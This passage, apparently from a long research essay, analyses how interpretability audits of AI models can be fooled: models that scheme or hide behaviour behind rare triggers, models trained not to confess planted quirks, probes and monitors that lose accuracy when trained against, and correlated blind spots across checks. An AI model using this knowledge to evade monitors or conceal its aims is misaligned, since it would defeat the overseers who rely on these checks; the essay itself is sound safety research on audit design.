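*M*(*x*) ≤ *A*(*x*) + *e* ≤ *T* − *m* + *e* < *T*

For the brake assistant, the number might be the probability that it tells an owner that a failed part has passed, with a limit of 2%. If the account never predicts more than 1% and is never off by more than half a percentage point, the true probability is at most 1.5%.

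This calculation doesn't depend on how the model was produced. If both conditions hold, the model is safe even if the developers discarded a thousand others, retrained this one until it passed the audit, or trained on the audit's score.

Conversely, if the assistant exceeds the limit on even one question, any account that matches it within *e* must predict more than *T* − *e* for that question, which is too high to pass. Retraining can therefore turn a failure into a clean result only by changing what the assistant does. In the earlier model of retraining until clean, the probability of concealment *h* would be zero. If any sound models passed, the likelihood ratio would be infinite after any number of rounds.

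But the error has to stay small over a whole answer. If the account's probabilities can be off by 0.01 percentage points at each token, the error over a 200-token answer could reach 2 points, which is as large as the limit.

### Every input, or only a sample

Auditors can establish that a mechanistic account matches the model on every input only by checking all the inputs or by proving it. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to check.

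Testing a random sample gives a much weaker result. If the account matches the model on a million random questions, auditors can be 95% confident that the two differ on fewer than about three questions in a million. An assistant that answers ten million questions a year could still depart from its account up to about 30 times a year. Training on the result of this test would reward a match on the sampled questions and do nothing to prevent bad behaviour on the rest.

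Some dangerous inputs would never turn up in a sample. Hubinger calls these "RSA-2048-style problems", after a huge number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A model could behave well until the factors appeared in its input, and testers who couldn't work them out couldn't trigger the bad behaviour. A full account could reveal that behaviour without the trigger, because it would have to include the step that checks for the factors and what the model does next. This is the strongest reason to want an account of the computation as well as more tests.

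### What the account leaves unexplained

In practice, researchers will have to allow for parts of the model they can't explain. They could assume the worst about those parts, which may make it impossible to prove anything useful, or assume that they are harmless, in which case training could leave a problem there that the audit misses.

A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the concern that an automatic search for explanations might miss scheming, where a model hides its aims until it can act on them. Scheming needn't affect how well the model performs, so a search that explains performance won't necessarily explain scheming. Researchers would need a search that reliably covered scheming without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance. One participant, who has returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied that ARC had much clearer answers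 to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier, but that the answers might not be more comforting.

### Who reads the account

A perfect match is easy to get, because a model's weights and the code that runs them already form a complete account of its behaviour on every input, though nobody can read that account. It is harder to show that an account never predicts bad behaviour.

Relying on people to read the account reintroduces human error. If the account were as long as the Linux kernel, as in Hubinger's description of Olah's view, reviewers would have millions of lines to check. If they missed the dangerous passage in 5% of unsound models, a developer who submitted 20 unsound models would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past review.

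Retraining on the reviewers' verdicts could be worse than this, because it might favour models whose dangerous steps are spread over many harmless-looking passages of the account. The reviewers could then reach the wrong verdict even if every line of the account were correct, because selection would have exploited weaknesses in how they read it.

If a computer checks a proof that the account is safe, people only need to trust the checker and read the statement that was proved, not the whole account.

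### Whether the statement is the right one

A proof that the brake assistant never says a failed part has passed wouldn't rule out the assistant changing the subject or calling the result "typical for this model". If developers retrained the assistant until such a proof existed, it might well learn one of these evasions. A smaller error or a larger margin wouldn't help, because even an accurate account would be checked against the wrong safety condition.

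The argument also covers only a model's behavior, not its goals. Méloux and colleagues found that different algorithms could fit the same small network perfectly, so an account could predict every answer and still be wrong about the goals behind them. Such an error hardly matters within the stated range of inputs, because a model that never acts on its bad goals there does no harm there. It would matter once people used the model on inputs outside that range.

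Someone also has to decide when an account is good enough to count as understanding, and developers have an interest in a lenient standard. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), the field still has no general logic for inferring formal claims about mechanisms from interpretability results.

Careful explanations have also turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe studies of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rotations. One team published an explanation in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. An auditor could reasonably have accepted either of the first two at the time.

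### Compact proofs

Proofs let us judge an explanation without relying on whether anyone feels they understand it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers, which they trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and on average they got 99.92% of all possible inputs right.

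The networks all solved the task in much the same way. The attention head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gave a number smaller by one, and then copied what it attended to, so the network usually output the largest number.

The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies and tested their approach on 604 further models trained on lists of various lengths. Each strategy consists of a calculation that produces a percentage from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy of any model of this design is at least that percentage. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

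| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its separate paths and check only simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what the attention head does | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining two varying quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify two of the paths further, with a crude limit on the error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

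Checking every input requires no understanding of the model. The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy uses the fact that if a model of this design is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied lists related to them. The shorter proofs assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Compared with checking every input, using the explanation made the proof about 67 million times shorter but reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 99.9% to 70.2%.

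The guarantees fall so much because a proof has to allow for small unexplained errors adding up, even if they mostly cancel out. Suppose 100 parts of a network each shift a score by one point, up or down at random. The total shift would typically be about 10 points, but a proof that can't rule out all the shifts going the same way has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several matrices that the model multiplies together. Each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

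The guarantee is valuable for audits because it holds for every model of the design, including any that developers have trained to get a higher percentage. If training raises the percentage from 70% to 90%, the true accuracy must be at least 90%. A probe's score has no such link to behaviour. In Hubinger's terms, the calculation is robust to training, though only for this one property.

Training models to raise the guarantee might even make them easier to explain. Gross and colleagues found that, with one type of proof, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention fitted the simple explanation more closely (R² = 0.41). But they compared finished models and didn't train any to raise the guarantee.

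An average can also hide the cases that matter most to an auditor. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the models actually made about 13,000. A model built to fail on one particular list could pass with a guarantee of 99.99%. Auditors would need a proof about the worst-case input, or a measure that gives enough weight to rare but disastrous failures.

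*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to evaluate explanations produced by any method, since more accurate explanations allow tighter guarantees and simpler ones allow shorter proofs. This is close to the neutral standard Hubinger wanted. But if guarantees weaken this much in a one-layer network, a worst-case proof for a network with dozens of layers will need much better ways to control the errors.

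### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones. ARC, which funded their project, works on this approach and has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. In what is called a heuristic argument, researchers estimate what a network will do from its weights, assuming that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. For the 100 errors above, the estimate would be about 10 points instead of 100.

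*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on networks with random weights. The method starts with the average and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. More detailed versions also track relationships among three or four quantities at once.

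In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat random sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 with the same amount of compute. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events, which are the hardest for ordinary tests to find. It estimated the probability of events that happen once in about 570,000 inputs with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

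Random weights are the easy case, though, because nobody has selected them. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action only when 30 internal conditions all hold, and each holds on half of all inputs. If the conditions are unrelated, the action happens about once in a billion inputs. Now suppose training has arranged the conditions in ten unrelated groups of three. In each group, the third condition holds exactly when the first two both hold or both fail. Any two conditions still look unrelated, but all three in a group hold on a quarter of inputs instead of an eighth. The dangerous action then happens about once in a million inputs.

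An estimate that tracked only pairs of conditions would be wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Tracking groups of three would correct it, but training on the improved estimate could favour relationships among four. The example is invented, and such relationships may be hard to create through training. But it shows why a heuristic argument lacks the protection of a proof, because it depends on the absence of coincidences that selection can produce.

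Wu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. They expect that a good estimate for a trained network, or for one chosen by an adversary, will probably require access to the training history or the selection process. Auditors who relied on heuristic arguments would then need an honest record of how the developers trained and selected the model. If the developers left something out, the estimate could be wrong even if the auditors made no mistake.

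ARC conjectures more broadly that analysing how a network works can always do at least as well as random sampling, which it calls the "matching sampling principle". It has also reported competitive results on several kinds of random mathematical problem, including counting the solutions of random logic puzzles. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic understanding. The test of an explanation would then be whether it supports good enough estimates, rather than whether it satisfies people.

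ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows these explanations to be as large and incomprehensible as the model itself, because only an algorithm needs to use them. This avoids the problem of human reviewers missing things, but people would have to trust the algorithm's estimates without being able to follow the reasons for them.

### Models that nobody can certify

Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who builds a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find. An audit that searches for problems would pass such a model, but one that requires a proof of safety would reject it, even if the auditors never found or suspected the hidden behaviour, because an unsafe model can't have a valid proof of safety.

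If auditors insist on a proof of safety, developers who keep retraining may end up with models that nobody can prove safe, whether or not they are. The developers will know that they have failed, whereas an audit that wrongly clears a model gives no warning.

This protection is expensive because many sound models would fail the audit too. Gross and colleagues' networks were right 99.9% of the time, but an audit that required a guarantee of 99% would have rejected practically all of them with every proof in the table except the one that checks all inputs. If a tenth of a developer's models are sound, and auditors can prove it for one in twenty of those, only one model in 200 would pass. At $10 billion per training run, the figure assumed in the reply to MacDermott, a certified model would cost $2 trillion on average.

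No developer would accept that, so developers would try to weaken the standard instead. They could ask for a narrower range of inputs, a larger permitted error or a large sample instead of a proof, and each concession would make it possible again for an audit to wrongly clear a model. Loosening the definition of a full account may be the most likely way to game one. Regulators could guard against this by setting the standard before they see which models fail it.

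There are also reasons to accept less than a full mechanistic account. Barez and colleagues report the view that waiting for complete understanding may be impractical or even counterproductive, because it would delay useful systems and experience with running them. They would generally let developers deploy models that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, with exceptions such as high-stakes uses.

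### How far away a full account is

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a set of tiny networks published as test cases for fully understanding models. The networks perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its researchers put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully. Qwen3-32B, the open language model whose neurons Cammarata studied, has about a billion times as many weights as the 32-weight network.

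Gross and colleagues studied networks with more weights than any in ARC's set, but their explanation had gaps. They couldn't find a short proof for the step in which the attention head copies a number, partly, they thought, because they didn't understand how the head does it. *AlgZoo* suggests that researchers probably need to be able to understand networks with a few hundred weights fairly easily before they can hope to understand a large language model completely.

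*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives an example of what mechanistic analysis cannot yet do. Anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves maths problems generated at random from a simple distribution, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

ARC's plan assumes that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which its director thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which the director thinks less likely than not. The director sees about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

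Steven Byrnes is also doubtful. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts that developers could safely train on interpretability tools if they understood a model well enough to detect any problematic thought, but calls this "a long-shot" and describes changing how the training works as more promising.

ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, and it is trying to automate its own research as quickly as possible. Automation may be the only way to explain a model with billions of weights, but it would also put selection pressure on the explanations. A search for high-scoring explanations can find one that is wrong. A proof checker would catch the error, but a heuristic estimate might not.

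## When several independent checks help

Without a full mechanistic account, auditors have to use partial checks, each of which misses some unsound models. Several checks together can catch far more of these models than a single check can, but only if they don't all miss the same ones.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose the auditors of the brake assistant use a probe, a search through sparse features and a circuit test, and each misses 10% of unsound models. If the misses are independent, a model that gets past the probe is no more likely than any other to get past the feature search or the circuit test. The chance that an unsound model passes all three is then

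0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of unsound models escape all three for one shared reason, for example because they deceive owners only about recalls and none of the test prompts mention recalls. The joint miss rate can't fall below 5%, however well the checks do on other models. If each check still misses 10% overall, it must miss a fraction *x* of the remaining 95%, where

0.05 + 0.95*x* = 0.10

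This makes *x* about 5.3%, and the joint miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 5.01%

That is 50 times the rate for independent checks, although each check looks just as good as before when auditors measure it alone.

Checks also flag some sound models by mistake. The table uses MacDermott's pass rates of 90% for sound models and 10% for unsound ones, and assumes false alarms are independent.

| Checks passed | Sound models that pass | Unsound models that pass, independent misses | Likelihood ratio | Unsound models that pass, 5% shared blind spot | Likelihood ratio |
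|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 81 | 5.3% | 15.4 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.1% | 729 | 5.0% | 14.5 |

When the checks share a blind spot, adding a third makes a clean result slightly weaker evidence that a model is sound, because the third check rejects 10% of the sound models that passed the first two but only about 5% of the unsound ones.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar calculation for techniques meant to keep AI systems safe. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it is less reliable.

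The same goes for audits. In the example with a blind spot, adding a third check that has the same blind spot and misses 10% of unsound models lowers the joint miss rate from 5.3% to 5.0%. Adding a cruder check that misses 30%, but whose misses are independent of the other two checks, would lower it to 1.6%.

### Why checks fail together

Every tool that reads activations depends on what the model computes while processing the auditors' prompts. If the brake assistant never deceives anyone on those prompts, the probe, the feature search and the circuit test may all have nothing to find. Tools that read the same layer can all miss information that the model holds in another layer. Probes built from the same labelled examples have the same gaps, and if one language model interprets the output of every tool, its mistakes affect all of them.

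Differences between tools are weak evidence that they fail independently. Wehner and Fritz argued that their ten toxicity probes were less likely to share failures because the probes had different weights. But all ten read the same layer and learned from the same text classifier's labels. If that classifier mislabeled some kind of insult as harmless, all ten probes would probably learn the same mistake.

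Checks of different kinds can also share causes of failure. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend partly on evidence in the text, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out those tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. An unsound model whose text contains no such evidence might therefore get past both a probe and a reader of the text.

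### Selection raises the correlation

Unsound models that pass one check are more likely than other unsound models to be in a blind spot that other checks share. In the example, the blind spot contains 5% of all unsound models, half of those that pass the probe, and 95% of those that pass both the probe and the feature search. The circuit test misses 10% of unsound models in general, but it would miss 95% of those that pass the first two checks.

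The correlation between the feature search's misses and the circuit test's misses also rises, from 0.47 among all unsound models to 0.90 among those that passed the probe. Developers who screen models with one tool will therefore underestimate how often the other tools all miss the same unsound model if they base the estimate on those tools' results on unscreened models.

Retraining can enlarge the blind spot, although discarding models can't. In the earlier example of retraining until clean, about 162 of 1,000 passing models were unsound in the better case. A second check that nobody had used during retraining, and that still missed only 10% of unsound models, would pass about 16 of them, so 2% of the models that passed both checks would be unsound. But if whatever hid the problem from the first check also hid it from the second in half of those 162 models, 81 unsound models would pass both,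 making up 9% of the models that passed. The value of the second check therefore depends mostly on how often a problem hidden from the first check is also hidden from the second, which can't be inferred from the second check's accuracy on ordinary models.

### The same behaviour from different training

An interpretability tool's reading can also change when nobody is training the model against it. Researchers often test these tools on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to behave in some odd or unwanted way. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues studied how much the results depend on how the models are trained in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained 61 small models of about a billion weights each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, or mentioning submarines in any military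 discussion.

There were seven recipes for training a quirk into a model. Six of them further trained a finished model on demonstrations of the quirk, on documents that conveyed it, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, called "integrated", repeated a stage of the OLMo model's original training with part of the data altered to fit the quirk, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice. Another 96 models were made by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the answers of one that has the quirk.

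A stronger quirk might simply be easier to detect, so they tuned the training until the models in each family showed it about equally often on prompts meant to trigger it. Nearly all the trained models came within six percentage points of the integrated version. They then tried to identify the quirk with four methods:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain language.
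- Activation steering exaggerates the difference between the retrained model's activations and the original's, and an AI investigator guesses the quirk from the resulting answers.
- The logit lens converts activations into the tokens they would favour if the model produced its output from them directly.
- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for how representations change from layer to layer.

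In the main tests, all four methods compared the model with an earlier version that didn't have the quirk. Even with this advantage, their success varied widely among models that behaved alike. The recipe that produced the most readable model depended on the quirk, the method and the base model. The integrated recipe nearly always produced one of the two least readable models for the oracle and for steering, but not for the logit lens on the Italian-food models.

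Adding unrelated data, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk, lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing only how the researchers produced the training data also shifted the oracle's readings. Shuffling the data hardly mattered, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences. However, the researchers tested shuffling only for the cake quirk.

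Distillation had the largest effect. On average, the oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models but only 16.3% of the time in those distilled from them. The rate for distilled models was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from demonstrations, 21.7% when it had learned from documents and 5.6% when it had learned from preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in the activations, and that a distilled model doesn't inherit this trace because it learns from the teacher's normal-sounding answers.

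If each attempt were an audit with no false alarms, a clean result from the oracle would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for the trained models and 1.2 for the distilled ones. Nobody had selected or trained any of these models to avoid the oracle. Developers who changed a flagged model's training recipe for an unrelated reason could therefore get a clean result without fixing the problem or trying to hide it.

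The experiment also shows how several checks can appear to confirm one another. Steering and both lenses used the same recorded activation differences, and the two lenses are identical at the last layer. On the distilled models tested with all four methods, the readings generally fell together. A developer who distilled a flagged model and saw all four readings fall might count them as four separate signs of repair, when one change in training had caused them all.

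The models were tiny and the quirks harmless, so deception in a large model may leave stronger or weaker traces. Sparse features also gave too little valid signal to include in the main comparison, so the study doesn't show how they rank against the other methods.

### Different tools on AuditBench

*AuditBench*, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, is a larger test of how tools complement each other. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

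Averaged over the tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

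The stronger training penalised what the models said, not their activations, so pressure on one kind of evidence could have weakened another. There are other possible explanations. The agent had to follow up what the tools showed by questioning the model, and that questioning may have become harder. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that the models in *AuditBench* aren't matched for how strongly they show the behaviours.

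Some tools helped the agent find different things. In one group of models, it found hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse features. No tool that used activations helped it find a model's habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With a tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found that habit in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

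But giving one investigator more evidence, rather than running a separate check, can make it less successful. With summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But its detection of a concealed concern for animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37, because it followed Petri's leads at the expense of its own. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Auditors could avoid this loss by running the two investigations separately and acting on a warning from either, though this would produce more false alarms.

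Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time, so their results don't show how often several tools would all miss the same model. Even if at least one check caught each of the 56 models, the rate at which all the checks miss a model could still be about 5%. To be 95% confident that this rate was below 0.1%, auditors would need to test about 3,000 independent unsound models. The 56 models are far from independent because they share 14 behaviours and four recipes.

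### Training against one check and testing the others

A check can stop working even if it is kept out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats this risk as a matter of degree that depends on how closely the failures of the evaluation checks track those of the training checks. In response, a reader proposed an experiment on *AuditBench*. Researchers would train the models against one detection method, then measure how much less often the models showed the planted behaviour and how much worse the other methods had become at detecting what remained.

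The second measurement would show how often concealment from one check carries over to another, the quantity missing from the retraining example. The results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the experiment also needs a control group given the same amount of training without the penalty. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the ordinary effects of retraining for the effects of training against the method.

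Nobody appears to have published this experiment on *AuditBench*. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on one kind of reading can change another kind that was not used in training. Preliminary work on one small model suggests that this sometimes happens between probes and text monitors, but not predictably.

The toxicity study tested transfer among probes of the same kind. When Wehner and Fritz used ten probes instead of one to choose the preferred answers, toxicity was about the same (15% with ten, 14% with one), but held-out probes had an AUC of 0.994 instead of 0.938. When they put the probes' scores in the loss, toxicity was 35% either way, and held-out probes did no better with ten (0.943) than with one (0.947). They concluded that extra probes add little if auditors can retrain a probe afterwards. The small gains are unsurprising because the probes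 have so much in common, and even the improvement to 0.994 could be due to chance.

Checks that differ more from one another may work better. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which using two different monitors together left a model less room for undetected misbehaviour than using either alone.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, in which Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained three open models by favouring responses whose written reasoning agreed with a probe's reading of the model's internal reasoning. In one task, the models multiplied two-digit numbers by writing out partial products, and the probe estimated whether a model was really adding these or just recalling the answer. The other tasks were two-step factual questions and questions with a misleading hint. For each task, the researchers then measured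 the agreement again with a second method they hadn't used in training, such as examining the model's attention patterns.

Agreement measured by the second method improved in all 27 combinations of model, task and training technique. The average gain was about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 when measured by the probe. The gains for multiplication and misleading hints were nearly as large by the second method as by the probe. On the factual questions, the gain was 0.06 by the second method and 0.11 by the probe, so nearly half of the apparent improvement was specific to the probe.

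Interventions supported the multiplication result. Among the examples that had moved into closer agreement, replacing the written partial products with wrong ones changed the model's output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. Hong and colleagues chose these examples partly by using the probe, which probably exaggerates the effect, but they found a smaller change in the same direction across the whole test set. In the other two tasks, interventions had about the same effect before and after training, which suggests the models had mainly learned to report their reasoning more accurately.

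This was a gentler test than the one proposed for *AuditBench*, because a model could earn the reward by describing its reasoning truthfully, whatever that reasoning was. Training therefore never pushed the probe towards a clean reading. Hong and colleagues also didn't measure whether the second method got worse at detecting the mismatches that remained.

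## How the use made of a signal affects how long it lasts

How quickly a probe stops working depends partly on how developers use its readings. In Fel and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the old probe lost much more accuracy when the training gradient ran through it than when its score was only part of the reward. Other uses put even less pressure on a signal, and having people investigate readings that look bad puts the least.

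### Whether to train on internals at all

Some writers on AI safety think developers should never use interpretability in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes him as writing, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned the argument into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique used to analyse that method, because they need the technique to detect when the model is misbehaving.

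Neel Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises a proxy for the behaviour developers want. People accept this for outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for internals. Using internals might even make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Whether such training does harm depends on facts that Nanda thought nobody yet knew, including whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one. New probes did work in the few settings that Fel and colleagues tried.

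In a comment on the post, Bronson Schoen argued that the main reason for the rule is to keep one detector out of training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the method's critics.

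Nanda answered that a model's internals provide more than one signal, so if linear probes break, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work. Developers can't assume this. When Szablewski and colleagues distilled models, readings from four methods generally fell at the same time, although nobody had trained against any of them.

### Gradients through the reading

Suppose developers want to lower the brake assistant's average deception score. To get the average, they multiply each possible answer's probability by its score and add up the results. A small change in the weights therefore changes the average by

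sum of (change in probability × score) + sum of (probability × change in score)

The first sum comes from the assistant giving different answers, and the second from the same answers getting different readings. Running the gradient through the probe adds the second sum. For a linear probe with weights *w*, an answer's change in score is *w* · (change in activations), so all of *w* affects how training adjusts the network. Training therefore doesn't need trial and error to find which changes to the activations lower the score.

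Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran the gradient through sparse features instead of a probe. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as incorrect financial advice, also behaves badly on unrelated prompts. They compared a Llama model before and after such training and chose 20 features whose directions could cause the misbehaviour in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

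They then repeated the training with a penalty on any of these features that became stronger than in a frozen copy of the original model:

penalty = max(0, strength now − strength in the original)²

For features that had weakened in the misaligned model, they penalised decreases instead.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to held-out prompts were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When the layers after the penalised one were also frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any loss of coherence. These results came from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

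Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced the return of misalignment to the penalised layer or earlier ones. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent its return, but replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's removed the misalignment. They then searched again and found other features in the same layer that could control the misalignment. Penalising both sets of features kept it lower.

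The dictionary reconstructed that layer's activations well throughout, so monitoring for rising reconstruction error would probably not have warned an auditor. An auditor who read only the original 20 features might have passed the misaligned model. This was a hard test, because the training data continued to reward bad financial advice. But Runjin Chen and colleagues had the same problem in 2025 with single directions for personality traits. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), when they penalised changes along a trait's direction, the model represented the trait along other directions instead.

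### Frozen and refreshed probes

Nanda worries more about refitting a probe regularly during training, for instance every 100 steps, than about training against a frozen one. A frozen probe always reads the same direction. If the model moves the information elsewhere, auditors can probably find it again by fitting a new probe after training. A regularly refitted probe follows the information each time it moves, so the score stays low only if the model loses the unwanted property or represents it in a way that no probe of that kind can read. This puts pressure on what Nanda calls "the property of being probeable", and could stop a new probe from working after training. Nanda concedes that refitting would probably also make the training more effective.

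A commenter objected that this gives no reason to stop after the first probe. Training against a probe can improve the model, move the information to where a new probe can read it, or move it to where probes can't. The commenter argued that if developers take that risk once and can still read the information, they have learned that this model tends to keep it readable, so the next round should be about as likely to turn out well as the first. Nanda replied that continuing to refresh the probe and train against it would put much more pressure on the ability to probe, and would eventually break it.

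Some invented figures show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose every model starts out unsound, and each round has an 8% chance of fixing it, a 90% chance of moving the information within reach of a new probe and a 2% chance of moving it out of reach. After one round, a new probe would pass 10% of models, and a fifth of those would be unsound. If developers instead keep refreshing the probe until it finds nothing, every model passes, and the unsound share is

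0.02 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 20%

The final probe no longer distinguishes sound models from unsound ones, but a model that passes is just as likely to be sound as before, and ten times as many models pass. If the odds stay the same from round to round, as the commenter assumed, refreshing is worthwhile. Nanda's concern applies only if the odds get worse as training goes on.

The evidence is mixed. New probes still worked after Libon and colleagues trained a model against a continually updated probe, but new linear probes barely worked after Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed a linear trace from an image model. One commenter suggested recomputing the probe continuously and running the gradient through the probe's fitting, so that training accounts for how the probe will adapt, but acknowledged that a nonlinear encoding could still defeat this.

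### The reading as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the update from each answer is roughly

(reward − average reward) × direction that makes the answer more likely

When a probe's score is part of the reward, it adds one number per answer, and the probe's weights *w* never enter the calculation. Training therefore follows only the first of the two sums, the change in which answers the model gives. Updating the model's weights still shifts its activations as a side effect, which may be why Fel and colleagues' probe lost some accuracy even without a gradient through it.

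In the puzzle experiment, new probes did equally well whether the model had been trained with rewards or with gradients through a probe. At least for that task, this counts against a guess by one commenter on Nanda's post that rewards would do more lasting damage. The commenter reasoned that a gradient through one probe might disable only that probe, while a reward might teach the model to avoid probes in general.

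Developers can remove the second sum by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original model. Training the model then can't change the score for a given text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims, in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. Probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's long answers, and the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes, trained to imitate the verdicts of a larger model with web search, scored the corrections and retractions. Computing these rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using the larger model, so developers have a strong financial reason to use probes this way.

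Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing its answers, and 13 came from hallucinations that the corrections resolved. For these figures, the probes also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

The corrections selected with the reward probes were about equally good whether the probes were run on the frozen copy or the trained model, so training hadn't noticeably damaged the probes. This test covered one training run and depended only on how the probes ranked the attempts, so it would have missed a uniform shift in the scores, which can make an audit's threshold useless. Prasad and colleagues think that learning the behaviour was easier for the model in this case than evading the probes, but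 accept that this could change with more training. A frozen copy also gives no protection against wording that a probe scores wrongly, which is how lies got past Cundy and Gleave's detector.

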